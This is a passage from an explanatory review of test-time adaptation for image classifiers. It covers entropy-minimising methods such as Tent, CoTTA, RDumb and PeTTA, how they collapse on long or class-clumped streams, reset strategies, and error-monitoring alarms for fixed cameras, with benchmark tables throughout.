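3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p_c · log p_c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Entropy is 0 when the network puts all the probability on one class, and highest when it spreads it evenly.
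4. Change every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. The change takes effect from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay frozen. Wang and colleagues chose to lower entropy, which makes the network more confident, because confident predictions are more often correct.

Tent was tested on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, altered by software in 15 ways, such as adding noise, blur or fog, at five strengths. Its error was 44.0%, against 49.9% for step 1 alone. The network was reset for each kind and strength of damage, so the test did not cover long runs. On a harder change, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, the network's error was 71.3% without Tent and 79.8% with it.

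### How entropy can fall along with accuracy

Suppose a camera's model gives each image a probability that it contains a person. Two of the four images below do.

| | Person, clear | Person, dim | Empty | Empty | Average entropy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4 of 4 |
| Good adaptation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4 of 4 |
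| Collapse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2 of 4 |

The last two models have the same entropy, so Tent's objective scores them equally. Wang and colleagues note that minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most likely class. Tent adjusts shared parameters on a whole batch to prevent this, but the table shows that a batch can have a trivial solution too.

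The mix of images can push a model towards collapse. Let z be the logit of "person", so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Lowering the entropy of the prediction for one image moves z away from 0 by an amount proportional to z · p · (1 − p). An image at p = 0.1 pushes z down by 0.198, and one at p = 0.6 pushes it up by 0.097. If a batch holds nine empty images at 0.1 and one dim person at 0.6, and all ten share a single adjustable shift, the average push is 0.168 towards "empty". With a learning rate of 0.01 and similar batches throughout, the model would classify the dim person as "empty" after about 250 batches. Real networks have thousands of scales and shifts, but an imbalance in the batch can affect them in the same way.

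A moderate rate of wrong pseudo-labels can make a self-adapting classifier fail. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, simulated a classifier that sorted single numbers drawn from two bell curves, centred on 0 and 2. It kept updating its estimate of each curve from the numbers it had assigned to that curve. When the researchers switched 10% of the correct "2" labels to "0" at every step, the estimated curve at 0 gradually widened and shifted until it covered all the data. Without the switching, the estimates stayed correct.

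### RDumb and 7.5 million images

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected in *RDumb* that earlier tests were too short to reveal collapse. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two kinds of damage to each ImageNet photograph and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other, much as fog might turn to rain. Because changes in difficulty could hide a decline, they first measured a frozen network's accuracy on every combination of damage, using 463 million images. They then chose sequences of these combinations on which its accuracy stayed near 34%, 17% or 2%. Each accuracy level had three speeds of change and three orders of damage, making 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. A camera that analyses one image a second would take about 87 days to collect enough images for one run.

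They ran eight existing methods on ResNet-50, a standard image network:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| RPL (teacher and student) | 7.5% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| SLR (also rewards an even spread of answers) | 22.2% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| CPL (learned objective) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
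| CoTTA (averaged teacher, random restoration) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (Tent's objective, skips unreliable images) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Five of the eight methods did worse than the frozen network at every level, and ETA did worse at two levels. Press and colleagues count seven failures, which must include EATA. EATA stayed above the frozen network here, but with a vision transformer, a different network design, it scored 38.5% at the medium level, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Recomputing μ and σ involves no learning, so it cannot accumulate errors, and it gave half to two thirds of the improvement that RDumb achieved.

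RDumb restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. This works because ETA, its adaptation method, adapts quickly. On image damage reserved for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had improved. In the tuning runs, accuracy was similar with resets every 1,000 batches (46.7%) and every 2,000 (46.4%), but fell to 42.1% with resets every 125. At one image a second, RDumb would reset about every 18 hours and take about three and a half hours to recover.

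Resetting limits the damage but does not guarantee higher accuracy than a frozen model. At the hard level, one of nine network designs scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen. Press and colleagues also checked whether the size of the network's parameters could serve as a warning sign, but the parameters grew dramatically only after accuracy had collapsed.

### CoTTA's averaged teacher and random restoration

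Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, had designed CoTTA specifically for streams that keep changing. It keeps two copies of the network and updates all their parameters:

1. The teacher labels the new images. Where the original frozen network has low confidence, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered versions of the image, 32 in the tests on small images.
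2. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.
3. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, θ′ ← α · θ′ + (1 − α) · θ.
4. Each of the student's parameters returns to its original value with a small probability p.

The average in step 3 smooths out mistakes in single batches but only delays the effect of a mistake that persists across batches. With α at 0.999, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way to the student in one step and 63% of the way in 1,000 steps. Random restoration is meant to keep the network close to its starting point without discarding all of its adaptation at once.

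On small photographs with 15 successive kinds of damage, the frozen network's error was 43.5% and Tent's was 20.7%. The averaged teacher reduced the error to 18.3%, adding the altered versions reduced it to 17.4%, and adding restoration reduced it to 16.2%. Wang and colleagues also used real driving pictures, 400 each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. They scored the overlap between predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes. On the night pictures, the frozen network scored 40.3. Tent's score fell from 40.2 in the first round to 29.8 in the tenth, while CoTTA's went from 41.2 to 41.0. The ten rounds contained 16,000 images, which is less than five hours of video at one image a second. In the far longer CCC runs, CoTTA fell below the frozen network.

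In the CCC runs, CoTTA restored 0.1% of its parameters at every step, so each one returned to its original value every 1,000 batches on average, as often as in RDumb. At the easy level, CoTTA's accuracy was 14.9% and RDumb's was 49.3%. The methods differ in other ways, but the timing of the restoration may explain part of the gap. RDumb restores all its parameters at once, whereas CoTTA's student never returns to the original network as a whole, and its teacher, which supplies the labels, keeps any errors it has absorbed.

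### Twenty visits to the same conditions

A surveillance camera goes through similar lighting every day. Hoang and colleagues imitated this by running each method through the same sequence of damage 20 times. They also ordered the images so that a few classes dominated each batch, although every class was equally common overall. These are the error rates on ImageNet-C, where the frozen network's error was 82.0%:

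| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| EATA | 60.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 68.3% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 63.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| ROID | 62.7% | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RDumb | 72.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 65.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |

EATA had the lowest error on the first two visits but was useless by the tenth, so a short trial would have misled an operator. After RoTTA collapsed on a ten-class dataset, it labelled nearly every animal "deer" and nearly every vehicle "airplane". Classes that the original network represents similarly merged first.

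PeTTA, the method Hoang and colleagues propose, tracks how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from their values on the original images. As the distance grows, PeTTA slows the teacher's updates and pulls the parameters harder towards the original network. A further loss term keeps the predictions close to the original network's. Hoang and colleagues say that PeTTA cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

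The comparison between PeTTA and RDumb is less clear. The PeTTA researchers describe resetting RDumb after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches of 64. In a CCC run where the frozen network's error was 83%, the PeTTA researchers report errors of 75% for RDumb and 64% for PeTTA. Press and colleagues measured 61% for RDumb at the level with the same frozen error. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reran the methods in one code base and found errors of 61% for RDumb and 77% for PeTTA at that level. In those runs, EATA also did worse than the frozen network at the hard level, which it had not done in 2023.

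### Resetting only when the answers narrow

Fixed resets have a visible cost. According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), accuracy drops sharply after each one, and no single interval is likely to suit every case. Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when the network's answers become concentrated on a few classes. They average the logits over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities p̂_c and compute

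C = Σ p̂_c · log p̂_c

With 1,000 classes, C ranges from about −6.9, when they share the probability equally, to 0, when one class has all of it. When C exceeds its running average, the program resets only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers the program resets. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards the values they had accumulated before the reset.

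| Accuracy on CCC, ResNet-50 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with fixed resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The reported 44% improvement over the next best method is the rise in accuracy from 15.4% to 22.2% at the hard level, where the model is still wrong on almost four images in five and so too inaccurate to use. At the other levels, the gain over ROID without resets is about two percentage points.

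The model's answers can also narrow because a herd actually fills the camera's view. Lim and colleagues argue that the running average then rises too, which prevents constant resets. They add that an unnecessary reset does little harm, since updates from such a one-sided batch would mislead the network anyway. In a test on one sequence, lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets and improved accuracy.

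### An alarm for a model that keeps changing

An operator can also let the model keep adapting and watch for rising error. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the sequential error tests from the section on chest X-rays to models that change at every step. The method counts how many new images the model is uncertain about. Suppose the model was uncertain but correct on 4% of the old, labelled images. If it is uncertain about 30% of the new images, it is probably wrong on at least about 26% of all the new images, before an allowance for chance. The method raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the original error rate by a set tolerance, usually five percentage points.

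Tent makes a network more confident whether or not it is right, so a fixed cut-off for "uncertain" would soon miss most errors. Schirmer and colleagues therefore reset the cut-off after each update by running the changed model on 1,000 labelled images from the original data. This probably also explains why the alarm can detect collapse. When they forced Tent to collapse by using a learning rate of 0.1, the model gave every image the same answer, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. A simpler check is to measure the adapted model's accuracy on the same stored images. A sudden drop means the adaptation has gone wrong, whatever the camera is recording.

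They also tested the alarm on two sets of real images that span many years, the school portraits and satellite pictures from Wild-Time. It sounded on the portraits, where error had risen past the limit, and not on the satellite pictures, where error rose but stayed within it. The settings allowed a false alarm in up to 20% of deployments.

The alarm may be slow to go off at a camera that has worked well for a long time, because it tracks the average error since installation. If the error is 10% for 300 days and then jumps to 50%, the average passes 15% only after another 43 days. Restarting the test every month would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

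### Frames that arrive in clumps

Most of the damage tests present images in random order, with all classes equally common. But at one frame a second, a batch of 64 images from a fixed camera covers about a minute and may show the same three parked cars throughout.

This disrupts even step 1 of Tent, which recomputes the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a feature responds to stripes and has a value of 10 for zebras and 2 for everything else. In a batch with equal numbers of both, μ is 6 and σ is 4, so zebras come out at +1 and the rest at −1. If a later batch contains only zebras, half at 9 and half at 11, μ is 10 and σ is 1. Half the zebras then come out at −1, the value that used to mean "no stripes". *NOTE* (2022) describes this as removing the content of the images instead of their style. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports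 that the failure can be catastrophic and that later layers are more sensitive to it, and proposes updating only selected features.

The effect of clumping the classes can be far larger than the gains in the damage tests. CoTTA's error on the small photographs was 16.2% with shuffled images. When Hoang and colleagues used the same kinds of damage but clumped the classes, its error was 82.2% on the first visit, although the frozen network's error was 43.5% in both studies. Lim and colleagues also clumped the classes in one test, using a setting with the same nominal value as one of Hoang and colleagues', and CoTTA's accuracy barely changed. How the classes are clumped evidently matters a great deal, so a method that passes one such test may still fail on a real camera.

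*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) used real portraits and satellite images and added label shift. On the satellite images with label shift, Tent, CoTTA and two similar methods were less accurate than the frozen model, even with the largest batches that fitted in memory. With very small batches, the accuracy of methods that depend on recomputed statistics fell almost to chance. *ADVMEM* (2025) is closer to video because it uses successive frames of the same tracked object, but the image damage is still artificial.

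Some findings from the artificial tests are therefore more applicable to fixed cameras than others. Collapse is likely to be at least as great a risk at a fixed camera as in the tests, because the camera's batches are less balanced. Cameras also tend to have few classes, and Lim and colleagues suspect that predictions become lopsided more easily when there are fewer classes. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* showed that the mix of species at wildlife cameras is severely unbalanced and changes over time. In Hoang and colleagues' test, by contrast, the classes arrived in clumps but evened out over the whole stream.

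The gains are likely to be smaller on real cameras, because the artificial damage in the benchmarks is severe. A frozen ResNet-50 is 34% accurate on CCC's easy level, and ETA with resets adds about 16 points. A frozen vision transformer is 55% accurate, and the same method adds five. A camera model that is already right nine times in ten has less room to improve and more accuracy to lose. Resets carry over best, since they return the model to a known state whatever the camera has recorded. In Hoang and colleagues' results, RDumb with very frequent resets stayed about nine points better than the frozen network on clumped ImageNet-C.

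None of these studies adapted a network to one fixed camera for months and checked it against human labels. An operator who wants to try this can run the frozen model alongside the adapted one on a random sample of frames. If the two disagree on 80 frames out of 1,000, a person has to label only those 80 to learn which model was more accurate on the whole sample.
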